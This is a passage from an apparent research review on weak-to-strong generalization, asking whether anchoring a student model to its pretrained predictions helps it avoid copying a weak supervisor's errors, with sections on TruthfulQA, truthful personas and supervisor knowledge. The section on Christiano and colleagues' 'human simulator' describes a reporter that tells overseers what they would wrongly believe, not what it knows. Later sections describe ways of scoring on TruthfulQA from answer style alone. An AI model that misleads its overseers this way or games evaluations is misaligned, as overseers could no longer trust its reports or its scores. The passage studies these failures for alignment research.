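Burns and colleagues list three properties that a well-elicited student should have. It should disagree with the labels where they are wrong, its answers should be consistent with one another, and getting those answers should require little change to the model. The last property is the main link to anchoring. If learning the task takes a smaller change than learning the supervisor's mistakes, limiting how much the model can change will let it learn the task without the mistakes.

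### Measuring how salient a task is

A task is salient to a model if it takes little change to elicit, but Burns and colleagues left open how to define salience well. One rough test is whether a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's frozen activations, can pick out the right answers. Others have measured how much fine-tuning has to change the model.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Even tens of thousands of parameters are a tiny fraction of a model with billions, so on these tasks a good solution lay close to the pretrained model.

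Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead. Their measure is

EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n L_test,

where ℓ_i is the model's loss on label i just before training on it, n is the number of labels and L_test is the final model's average loss on new questions. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 1 bit on each true-or-false label. If it grasps the task after five labels and has a loss of 0.2 bits from then on, its EDL is 5 × 0.8 = 4 bits. If it guesses for 500 labels before grasping the task, its EDL is 400 bits. Both models start with the same zero-shot score, but the first probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn it. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families and found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, in many cases a few bits from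 a single example.

A low count does not prove that the model already had the ability, because some behaviours are easy to learn from scratch. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) therefore adds a control. It trains a random fraction of a model's parameters for 100 steps and divides the resulting score by the score with all parameters trained. It then repeats this with models of similar size thought to lack the behaviour.

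With weak labels, these measures would show how easily the student learns the labels, including the mistakes. Anchoring depends on whether the truth is more salient than the supervisor's mistakes, and a developer needs some correct labels to find that out.

Some evidence suggests that raising salience helps. In the reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred. They then fine-tuned it on weak preference labels as before. The extra step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have given the student examples of good replies as well as making the task more salient.

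### Prompting and chess

A model that already knows the answers might need only a good prompt. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts, prompts with five correctly labelled examples, and fine-tuning on correct labels. Both kinds of prompt did poorly for most model sizes, and five-example prompts were competitive with fine-tuning only for the largest models. Five true-or-false labels contain at most five bits, so those models must already have had nearly everything else they needed to do the tasks.

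The prompts worked less well when the weak supervisor labelled the examples, as expected, since a supervisor with 65% accuracy gets all five labels right only about 12% of the time. But for the largest students, a prompt with five weakly labelled examples did about as well as naive fine-tuning on the full set of weak labels, and sometimes better. The thousands of additional labels added little, as the elicitation view would predict. However, Burns and colleagues suspect that seeing similar questions in pretraining helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning.

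Chess puzzles are the clearest case of a pretrained model having more skill than its weak labels could convey. The pretraining data included move lists from games by players rated 1800 or higher. Each puzzle is a game in the same format for the model to continue, so the zero-shot prompt looks just like pretraining text. Zero-shot accuracy rose with model size. This existing skill explains how fine-tuning on 50,000 weakly labelled puzzles could make some students worse. Anchoring them to their original predictions would probably have limited the damage.

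In another, less encouraging chess experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only, with a maximum rating between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The models did about as well on these hard puzzles as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse. Either the models had no further skill to elicit, or the easy puzzles failed to elicit it. On language tasks, however, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

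This difference matters for the long-term plan in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post by Jan Leike, one of the study's researchers. He proposes training a large model on questions people can answer so that it generalises the concept of truth to questions they cannot. The chess result shows that correct labels on easy problems do not always improve answers to hard ones.

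### Do larger students prefer the truth?

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, whether they measured agreement by counting matching answers or by cross-entropy. On the elicitation view, this happens because a larger model represents the truth more saliently and so has a stronger alternative to the supervisor's mistakes.

On a true-or-false question, however, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is always right. The trend on language tasks therefore shows that larger students were more accurate on the questions their supervisors missed, but not why. Chess is more informative because a student can reject one wrong move and play another wrong one. Larger chess students agreed less with their supervisors, but with the smallest supervisors, accuracy stayed roughly flat as students grew.

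Another explanation is that large models are bad at imitating small ones, at least with limited data. Earlier work on distillation found that networks have trouble matching one another's predictions even when they have the capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues made imitation harder by adding random noise to the weak labels. The students imitated the supervisor less, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

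In another experiment, on SciQ, the student was a linear classifier that used all the features in a language model's internal representation, while its supervisor used only some of them. The student could therefore reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, and it barely outperformed the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the same student did much better than its labels. The student had the same features in both cases, so the difference came from whether it could reproduce the errors rather than from the information in its features.

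Fully fine-tuned students also learned errors much faster when the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts than when the errors came from a small model, although both sets of labels were equally accurate overall. The low rate of copying errors in ordinary experiments is therefore weak evidence that large models are biased towards true answers.

If a student had to change more to learn the supervisor's mistakes than to learn the task, general limits on its weights should have helped. In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither helped significantly, perhaps because their students were already bad at imitating the supervisor.

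### A starting point near the truth

Yao and colleagues model the elicitation argument mathematically in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the correct output depends only on how far the input lies along one hidden direction. Learning the task in this setup, called a single-index model, means finding that direction. The supervisor has its own direction, which is partly aligned with the hidden one.

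In this model, pretraining finds the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most, which helps if that direction is close to the hidden one. The method cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite, so the weak labels determine which of the two to use. The supervisor's first contribution is therefore a single bit that points to one of two directions pretraining has already found.

A student with no pretraining starts in a random direction. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, that direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, with a correlation of about 1/√d, or 0.07 when d is 200. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, such a student learns essentially nothing on the hard tasks that Yao and colleagues consider, even from correct labels.

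The situation is different inside a basin around the truth. Let w be the student's direction, v the true one and L the average loss on weak labels. Yao and colleagues prove that, inside the basin,

⟨∇L(w), w − v⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v‖² − φ‖w − v‖.

Here μ is the strength of the pull toward the truth and φ is the most the supervisor's bias can distort the gradient. The right-hand side is positive when the student is farther than φ/μ from the truth, so training on the weak labels still brings it closer. Within that distance, the bias can cancel the pull. The student therefore improves at first and then levels off at an error set by the supervisor's bias.

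Under the theorem, the student is certain to beat its supervisor only if the supervisor lies outside the basin. The loss on weak labels and its gradient are both zero at the supervisor's own direction, so by the inequality, a supervisor inside the basin must be within φ/μ of the truth. The theorem only limits the student's final squared distance to a little over 2φ²/μ², which is more than the supervisor's. If the supervisor is outside the basin, the student, which starts inside it, was already closer to the truth and would have beaten the supervisor without training.

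The simulations suggest a basin that reaches about 50 degrees from the truth, whereas the proofs guarantee only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees. With a supervisor whose correlation with the truth was 0.5, a student whose own correlation started at 0.1 never caught up. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9, already ahead of the supervisor, improved quickly and then levelled off. In a separate test, a student that began behind its supervisor overtook it when the learning rate was in the right range. At a rate about ten times higher than that range, even students with excellent starting points ended up perpendicular to the truth.

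Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They fine-tuned 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B on labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor of the same family. The students had to predict which chatbot reply was more helpful or more harmless, with 4,000 weakly labelled examples for training and 4,000 for testing. Students from about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not outperform the supervisor. Accuracy rose steadily with later checkpoints, then fluctuated around a plateau.

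This shows that these models needed pretraining to beat their supervisors, but it doesn't show what they gained from it. A model that has barely begun pretraining cannot process the conversations and would probably fail even with correct labels. Over the first 50 checkpoints, linear-probe accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in student accuracy. Pretraining loss accounted for 26% to 45%, and for OLMo on helpfulness it accounted for very slightly more than probe accuracy did. Some correlation was inevitable, because almost everything about a language model improves early in pretraining.

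*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes less knowledge at the start. The student starts with a small subspace that contains the right direction, but has to learn the direction from the weak labels. The number of examples it needs grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace. With 10,000 dimensions and a 100-dimensional subspace, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner without the subspace would need at least on the order of 10,000. But the supervisor's errors limit how accurate the student's direction can be. The theory explains why a pretrained student can learn a task from few examples labeled by a weak supervisor, but does much less to explain why the student would surpass that supervisor.

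### Knowing the answer and knowing which questions are alike

A student can also beat its supervisor without any prior idea of the answer. Suppose that 25 training questions depend on the same rule, and that the supervisor labels each correctly 65% of the time, with independent errors. If pretraining has taught the student to recognise the questions as alike, it can adopt the majority label and get the rule right about 94% of the time.

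*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds this kind of noise filtering in linear regression. The student copies the teacher's error one for one in the patterns it learns, and gains by not learning some noisy patterns. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations from earlier theory, including greater capacity, heavier regularisation and early stopping. None of these requires the student to know the answer beforehand. They are less convincing for SciQ, where the facts are separate and each has few labels to average over, than for tasks such as judging sentiment, where one rule covers every example.

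In an experiment with images, a student that had never given an answer became more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label pictures for DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. A classifier trained on the larger DINO model's features with AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% with correct labels. Because the DINO model had not learned category names, it had no zero-shot predictions that could serve as an anchor, and its useful prior lay entirely in its representation of the images.

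A language model's zero-shot predictions may be a poor guide to what it represents. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can get the same zero-shot score. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for knowledge in a model's activations because training a model to imitate people can lead it to repeat their mistakes. However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* found that such methods can pick up prominent features of the activations other than knowledge.

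The elicitation argument therefore supports some anchors better than others. The chess models' prompt matched their pretraining text and their zero-shot moves were already good, so an anchor on outputs would preserve those moves. The smaller language models did poorly with prompts and much better after fine-tuning, so the same anchor would limit their improvement. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues similarly that in reinforcement learning, a strong penalty for leaving the reference model may restrict training to amplifying behaviour the base model already shows. A developer with a few dozen correct labels can check for this problem by comparing the model's accuracy with and without worked examples in the prompt. If a few examples raise accuracy sharply, the model has knowledge that its zero-shot predictions don't reflect, and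 those predictions make a poor anchor.

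## The view that the pretrained model repeats what people say

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the training loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Suppose 68% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular myth and 32% give the true answer. The loss is lowest, at an average of 0.63 nats per answer, when the model assigns the true answer a probability of 0.32. If the model assigned it 0.95, the loss would average 2.05 nats, so more pretraining on the same text would lower that probability toward 0.32 and make the myth more likely again.

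Anchoring can do harm even when the weak label is right. If the pretrained model gives the true answer a probability of f_0 = 0.32 and the supervisor gives it 0.65, an even mixture of the two is 0.485. This is below 0.5, so the student learns the myth. Sceptics of anchoring expect this wherever a mistake is common in written text.

### Questions that people get wrong

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to test for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high likelihood under the model's training text. Some errors have other causes. When the researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A larger model should be better at multiplication, but it should also be better at learning which myths people repeat.

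The test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot, and that coughing can help stop a heart attack. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they included without trying them on the model.

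An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. The raters therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. As a human baseline, one person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, and 94% of their answers were true and 87% were both true and informative. Among the models, GPT-3 gave the highest share of true answers, 58%, with a prompt that introduced the answers as those of a careful professor. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

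| GPT-3 parameters | Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Trivia examples | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Trivia examples | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | Trivia examples | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | Trivia examples | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion | Careful professor | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion | Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

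The study's best-known result was that larger models were less truthful, but much of the drop came from small models failing to answer the question. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, which is true, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Among informative answers, the share that were true was nearly the same for the smallest model (20%) and the largest (19%).

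A multiple-choice version gives better evidence that scale made models less truthful. In it, Lin and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to a list of true answers relative to a list of false ones, which is close to what an output anchor uses. Larger models generally did worse here too, and no model did significantly better than chance.

### Imitation or confusion?

Lin and colleagues selected over half of the questions because GPT-3 answered them incorrectly, so odd phrasing, rather than popular misconceptions, might have caused some of the errors. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 gave China as the origin of fortune cookies, which is a myth, but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies. It gave flying as a use for broomsticks and cleaning floors as a use for mops. Larger models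 were more truthful than smaller ones on these matched controls, so the form of the questions was not the main difficulty.

Lin and colleagues also paraphrased the questions. GPT-3 answered that goldfish have a three-second memory under every wording they tried, and scores across the whole set hardly changed. The open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were not used to choose the questions, were also less truthful at larger sizes. GPT-3's average truth score still fell on the 380 questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered, from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest, though the drop was smaller than on the full set.

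These checks make a syntax problem unlikely, but Lin and colleagues say semantic weaknesses are harder to rule out. Hardly anyone believes that broomsticks fly, so GPT-3 probably answered as if the question were about a story, and a few labels could teach a student to take such questions literally. The knuckle question is more troubling for anchoring because many people who write about it sincerely believe the wrong answer, and a human supervisor might too.

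### Newer models and flaws in the test

The scores in the table come from a 2021 study of GPT-3, and the trend with model size has since reversed. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Evans, Chua and Lin report that larger recent models do better, even among base models. They are less sure that this holds when base models write their own answers without examples. Base models also score well below chat models that match them on general ability tests, so training after pretraining seems to make models more truthful. Whether it also makes them better anchors depends partly on how it affects their calibration.

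Better base models are evidence against the prediction that anchors get worse as students grow. These models may have learned from better text, or become better at telling reliable writing from unreliable. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so some models may have seen them in pretraining.

Post-trained models give far more answers that are both true and informative. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 61.1% for its baseline on all 817 questions, whereas GPT-3 did not exceed 24% with any prompt tested. Part of the difference may come from the grading, since rewording the automated judge's instructions changed scores by seven points on identical answers.

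Avoiding myths is also a different skill from knowing facts. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), the open model DeepSeek R1 8B answered 70% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully but got 4% right on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Its TruthfulQA answers were informative 63% of the time, so some of the truthful ones said little.

The multiple-choice versions have a more basic flaw, which is that the options alone can reveal the right answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. For instance, when several options are paraphrases of one another, a test-taker can rule them all out. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list, which suggests that they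 had not been exploiting the extra options.

Removing the extra options did not fix the problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on half of the new pairs with the questions hidden. It picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports 68.9% accuracy using only six features of an answer's style, such as length and amount of hedging. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

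This criticism does not apply to the original results on free-form answers, because the models saw no options. It matters more for methods that train on the benchmark, with or without labels, because a student can score well by learning the style of true answers. *Judging by the Cover* includes a test on 131 new questions where the false answer is written in the style typical of true ones. A three-billion-parameter Llama model trained as a classifier on the TruthfulQA pairs got only 27% of these right.

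### A mixture of authors

Pretraining text contains both truth and myths, and *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns which kinds of author tend to write each. On this account, authors who tend to be truthful share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and the model groups them into a truthful persona. Given a prompt, the model infers which persona is likely to be writing and continues accordingly.

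Suppose 30% of the authors who write about some question are experts, who state the truth 95% of the time, and the rest do so 5% of the time. With no clue about the author, the model predicts the truth with probability

f_0 = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32.

Now suppose experts are ten times as likely as non-experts to word the prompt this way. The odds that an expert is writing rise from 3:7 to 30:7, a probability of 0.81, and f_0 becomes 0.81 × 0.95 + 0.19 × 0.05 = 0.78. The prediction now favours the right answer, although the model and its knowledge are unchanged. Any wording that experts are more than 7/3 times as likely to use raises f_0 above 0.5. Averaging the new f_0 with the supervisor's 0.65 gives 0.715, so the student learns the right answer.

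This account may also explain why anchors look good on SciQ. Most people who write about bronchioles are probably writing textbooks or copying from them, so expert views dominate the text on that topic. Experts may be in the minority among people who write about knuckle-cracking.

GPT-3's results under different prompts only partly fit the account. The conspiracy-theorist prompt cut the share of answers that were both true and informative from 18% to 11%, as expected if the prompt suggests an unreliable author. The professor prompt raised that share only to 21%. Most of its effect on truthfulness came from uninformative answers, and the prompt had asked for "I have no comment" whenever the professor was not certain. Naming an expert in the prompt may therefore not be enough to give developers a better anchor.

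Joshi and colleagues looked for personas in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. A linear probe applied to the model's activations at the end of a question, before it began to answer, predicted better than chance whether the answer would be true. The wording of the question therefore carried some information about how truthful the model would be.

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the other 20%, its truthfulness rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Facts about blood types don't help a model answer questions about the climate, so they conclude that training had switched the model's persona. A quarter as many examples worked as well, which also suggests that the model had little new to learn.

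Part of that gain may come from style, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, because correct answers on TruthfulQA often begin with "no". They also tested the models on 83 questions about misconceptions from another source. On these, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The test is small, but it raises the possibility that wrong labels shift a model's general truthfulness more easily than right ones do.

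A persona can form only if the same authors are reliable on many subjects. Joshi and colleagues showed this with small transformers trained on arithmetic equations. Each equation named the agent that wrote it, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one dataset, some agents were truthful about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. A model trained on it predicted that a truthful agent would also be truthful about an operator that agent had never used in the training data. In another dataset, each agent was truthful about different operators, and the model trained on it did not generalize this way. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about the new operator.

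### The human simulator

If the mixture account is right, a student can treat a weak supervisor as another author and infer from the labels which kind of author it is. Suppose a supervisor labels 20 questions, 13 with the truth and 7 with the popular myth. A student that models only the two kinds of author above will assign odds of about 20 million to one that the supervisor is an expert. It then gives true answers a probability of 0.95 and outperforms its supervisor.

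The example can also include a third kind of author, one person in a million, who believes the same myths as this supervisor and writes accordingly 95% of the time. After the same 20 labels, this third kind is about 3,000 times as probable as the expert. The student then predicts the supervisor's mistakes as well as the correct answers.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use the term "human simulator" for a model that repeats what people would say. In their scenario, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. But a thief could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so the video looks fine. To predict that video, the system would have to represent the tampering internally. The developers therefore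 train an added part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator puts the model's internal representation of the diamond into words. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Both have the same loss if the people who label the training examples are always right, but the simulator has the lower loss if they ever make a mistake, because it reproduces the mistake.

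Christiano and colleagues considered whether penalising complexity, for example through early stopping or weight decay, could favour the translator. A simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a way to find each human concept inside the AI system. But the human model has a fixed size, and if the AI system represents the world in terms of atoms, finding the concept "diamond" could be more complex than simulating a person. They were somewhat more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a translator can reuse inferences the system has already made. A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict. In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, pointed out that a simulator could earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers.

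These worst-case arguments show that a penalty could select the wrong reporter, but not how often it would. In a language model, however, the simulator has an advantage missing from the vault scenario, because pretraining has already taught the model to predict what people write. A student that answers as people do may need to move very little from its pretrained predictions. If so, a KL penalty toward those predictions would favour the simulator over a student that contradicts popular opinion.

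Burns and colleagues use the term imitation saliency for the concern that future models will copy human mistakes more easily than today's students copy those of small models. In the example, a student supervised by GPT-2 may have seen no author like its supervisor during pretraining, and so may imitate the expert instead. A student supervised by people has been pretrained on text from millions of authors like them. With human labels, larger students might therefore copy more mistakes, reversing the earlier finding. An anchor would offer little protection in that case, since no mixture of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can correct a myth that the supervisor shares with most authors.

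### What a model represents and what it writes

Defenders of pretrained knowledge reply that a model can write a falsehood and still represent the truth internally. In arithmetic experiments, for example, Joshi and colleagues used linear probes to read off both the true result and the false one just before the model answered. Whichever agent the equation named, the probes recovered the true result at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation succeeded less than 50% of the time. The network had apparently computed both results and then selected one according to the agent, so fine-tuning such a model to be truthful would only have to change which result it selects.

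Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a reason why prediction alone could produce this separation. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that can tell which kind it has just read will predict the following text better. Their one-layer transformer memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones. They found evidence of the same pattern in pretrained language models.

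These experiments support the elicitation view and methods that read a student's activations or leave its outputs free to change. They give much less support to an anchor defined by outputs. When f_0 is 0.32, a student that moves to 0.95 has a divergence D_KL(f_0 ‖ f) of 1.43 nats, however clearly the pretrained model represents the truth. The penalty discourages the change that elicitation is meant to produce. If the developer instead uses the anchor's prediction under the expert prompt, where f_0 is 0.78, the divergence for the same answer is 0.17 nats. Choosing the anchor's prompt carefully and checking it on questions with known answers could therefore matter more than tuning the strength of the penalty.

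The model's internal separation of true from false statements may also reflect what kind of author would write them rather than whether they are true. Joshi and colleagues caution that they do not know which features define the truthful persona, or whether those features are superficial. A representation of what reliable people write would lead a student away from the knuckle myth, because doctors have written against it, but it would also reproduce any mistake those people share. Under Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis, a model could not extend its truthfulness to subjects on which its training text contains no true statements.

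## The view that weak labels add knowledge, and the errors both sources share

Supporters and critics of elicitation both focus on what the student learned in pretraining. A third view is that the supervisor also has some knowledge that the student lacks. For example, a company's clerks may know which complaints count as urgent under internal rules that may not appear in any public text. If a pretrained model sorts the complaints differently, the clerks are right, and a strong anchor would keep the student from learning this from them.

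The supervisor in a weak-to-strong experiment also has knowledge of the task, because researchers first fine-tune it on thousands of correct labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to measure how much of this knowledge reaches the student.

### An anchor less accurate than the labels

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion. They ran all 12 pairs on 15 true-or-false language tasks, including SciQ and BoolQ. In each run, the supervisor trained on about 5,000 questions and the student on about 5,000 others. Student training used the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues and updated only low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to frozen weights.

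| Model | Average accuracy | Points above the initial student |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 75.1% | 0 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Strong ceiling, trained on correct labels | 86.3% | 11.2 |
| Either the supervisor or the ceiling is right | 89.2% | 14.1 |

The weak labels were more accurate than the student's initial predictions. An anchor strong enough to hold the student at its starting point would have left it 7.4 points below a student trained on the weak labels and 4.1 points below one that copied the supervisor exactly. A weaker anchor might still have helped if the initial student was confident mainly where it was right, but the experiment did not include one.

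Goel and colleagues obtained the 75.1% by training a small classifier on top of the pretrained model, not by zero-shot prompting, so a prompt might have given a better or worse anchor. They also dropped three other supervisors from the study. On some tasks, those supervisors were less accurate than the initial student, and training on their labels made the student worse. The remaining supervisors' average lead of 4.1 points therefore depends partly on this selection, and an anchor would probably have helped in the dropped runs.

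Goel and colleagues present the last row of the table as a higher ceiling for weak-to-strong training, because a student could in principle combine all the knowledge in both models. To reach it, the student would have to identify which model to follow on each question. The figure is also poor evidence that the supervisor adds much knowledge. Replacing the supervisor with coin flips would raise the combined score to about 93%, because coin flips would be right on half of the ceiling model's errors. The supervisor was right on only about a fifth of them.

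### Which answers came from the supervisor?

Goel and colleagues separated the two sources of knowledge by dividing the questions into four groups, according to whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each answered correctly. If only the ceiling model was right, a correct answer from the student must have come from its own pretraining. If only the supervisor was right, they attribute the student's correct answer to the supervisor's knowledge. The approximate shares in the table below follow from the average accuracies above.

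| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Share of test questions | Student accuracy on test questions | Student accuracy on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% | 98% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 71.9% | 56% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42.2% | 59% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% | 9% |

Elicitation explains more of the student's success than the supervisor's knowledge does. The student did better on questions where only elicitation could help, and there were over three times as many of these as questions where only the supervisor's knowledge could. But the student still scored 42.2% on the second group, well above the 12% it scored where both models were wrong. Goel and colleagues conclude that the student also learned things from its supervisor that correct labels had not brought out of the strong model.

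But chance could account for much of the 42.2%. Goel and colleagues found that training on a different random half of the data changes about 11% of a model's predictions. If that rate holds for the ceiling model and its accuracy stays the same, half of the changes would correct wrong answers. Those corrections would cover 5.5% of all questions, and the ceiling model was wrong on only 13.7%, so retraining it would correct about 40% of its errors without a supervisor. The questions the supervisor got right are also likely to be easier than those both models missed. A better comparison would be a second ceiling model, trained on correct labels for the same questions the student saw.

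The training questions give clearer evidence that the student did not copy its labels blindly. Where the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed, the student gave the supervisor's label 59% of the time when it was right and 44% when it was wrong. On test questions, for which the student had seen no labels, the rates fell to 42% and 28%. Goel and colleagues interpret the drop as the student falling back on its prior for new questions.

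A supporter of the third view could argue that the student already returns toward its pretrained beliefs without a penalty, so an anchor would remove even more of what the supervisor taught it. But on these tasks, that return removes more of the supervisor's mistakes than its knowledge. Because the student follows the supervisor less often on test questions, it gains about 1.6 points of accuracy from questions that only the ceiling model gets right and loses about 0.5 from questions that only the supervisor gets right. The developer can't use the ceiling model as an anchor, though. The anchor available in this experiment was the initial student, which was 11 points less accurate.

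### Students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves

If the supervisor contributes knowledge the student lacks, a student should gain more from a supervisor whose errors differ from its own. Goel and colleagues measured similarity with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For a true-or-false question, let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities that two models give to the correct answer. The observed agreement c_obs is the average of p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) over all questions. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement c_exp uses the same expression with each model's average probability, which gives the agreement between two independent models with the same average probabilities. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a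 κ of 1 means they always agree.

Across the 180 runs, similarity between the supervisor and the initial student had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's gain. Some of this is almost automatic, because an initial student that is close to guessing has a κ near 0 with any supervisor and also has the most room to improve. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation.

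Similarity also varied much more between tasks than between pairs of models on the same task. The 180 runs are therefore closer to 15 independent comparisons, and the reported p < 0.01 is probably too optimistic. The direction of the result still fits the third view, but a developer could not use κ alone to decide how strongly to anchor.

### Easy skills from the teacher, hard skills from pretraining

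Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe how the two kinds of knowledge can complement each other. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to that language, so the student's pretraining may not have covered them. Logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, so a well-pretrained student already has it.

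In their mathematical model, each skill is a direction in the space of inputs, and the correct output is

y = σ_e(x · β_e) + σ_h(x · β_h),

where β_e is the easy direction and β_h the hard one. The function σ_e has a linear trend, so outputs tend to rise or fall as the input moves along β_e, and a learner can detect this from the first gradient step. The function σ_h has no linear trend. An example is z² − 1, which has the same value at z and −z.

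The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on correct labels. When the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, it learns the easy direction and essentially nothing about the hard one. The student's initial weights already contain the hard direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights are aligned with both directions.

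They also warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard direction. The labels contain almost no trace of that direction, so a student that fitted them perfectly would have to ignore it. The proof covers only a single step and does not establish when the forgetting would begin. It also shows that the student's weights contain both directions, but not that its predictions are more accurate.

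This model supports a selective anchor, since the student needs to keep β_h but move along β_e. A penalty on all changes to the student's outputs protects the hard skill but also slows learning of the easy one, because the initial student's answers reflect no knowledge of β_e.

Moniri and Hassani's results on ridge regression show how an anchor that contains no knowledge can limit a student. Ridge regression penalises the squared size of a model's coefficients, which pulls them all toward zero. They prove that if the teacher was trained with at least the optimal amount of this penalty, a student that applies it again to the teacher's labels can never beat the teacher, because the extra shrinkage removes signal that the labels contained. Making the student's penalty lighter along a direction learned in pretraining lowers its error by an amount proportional to the square of that direction's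 correlation with the truth, which can be enough to beat even a well-tuned teacher.

### When both sources are wrong

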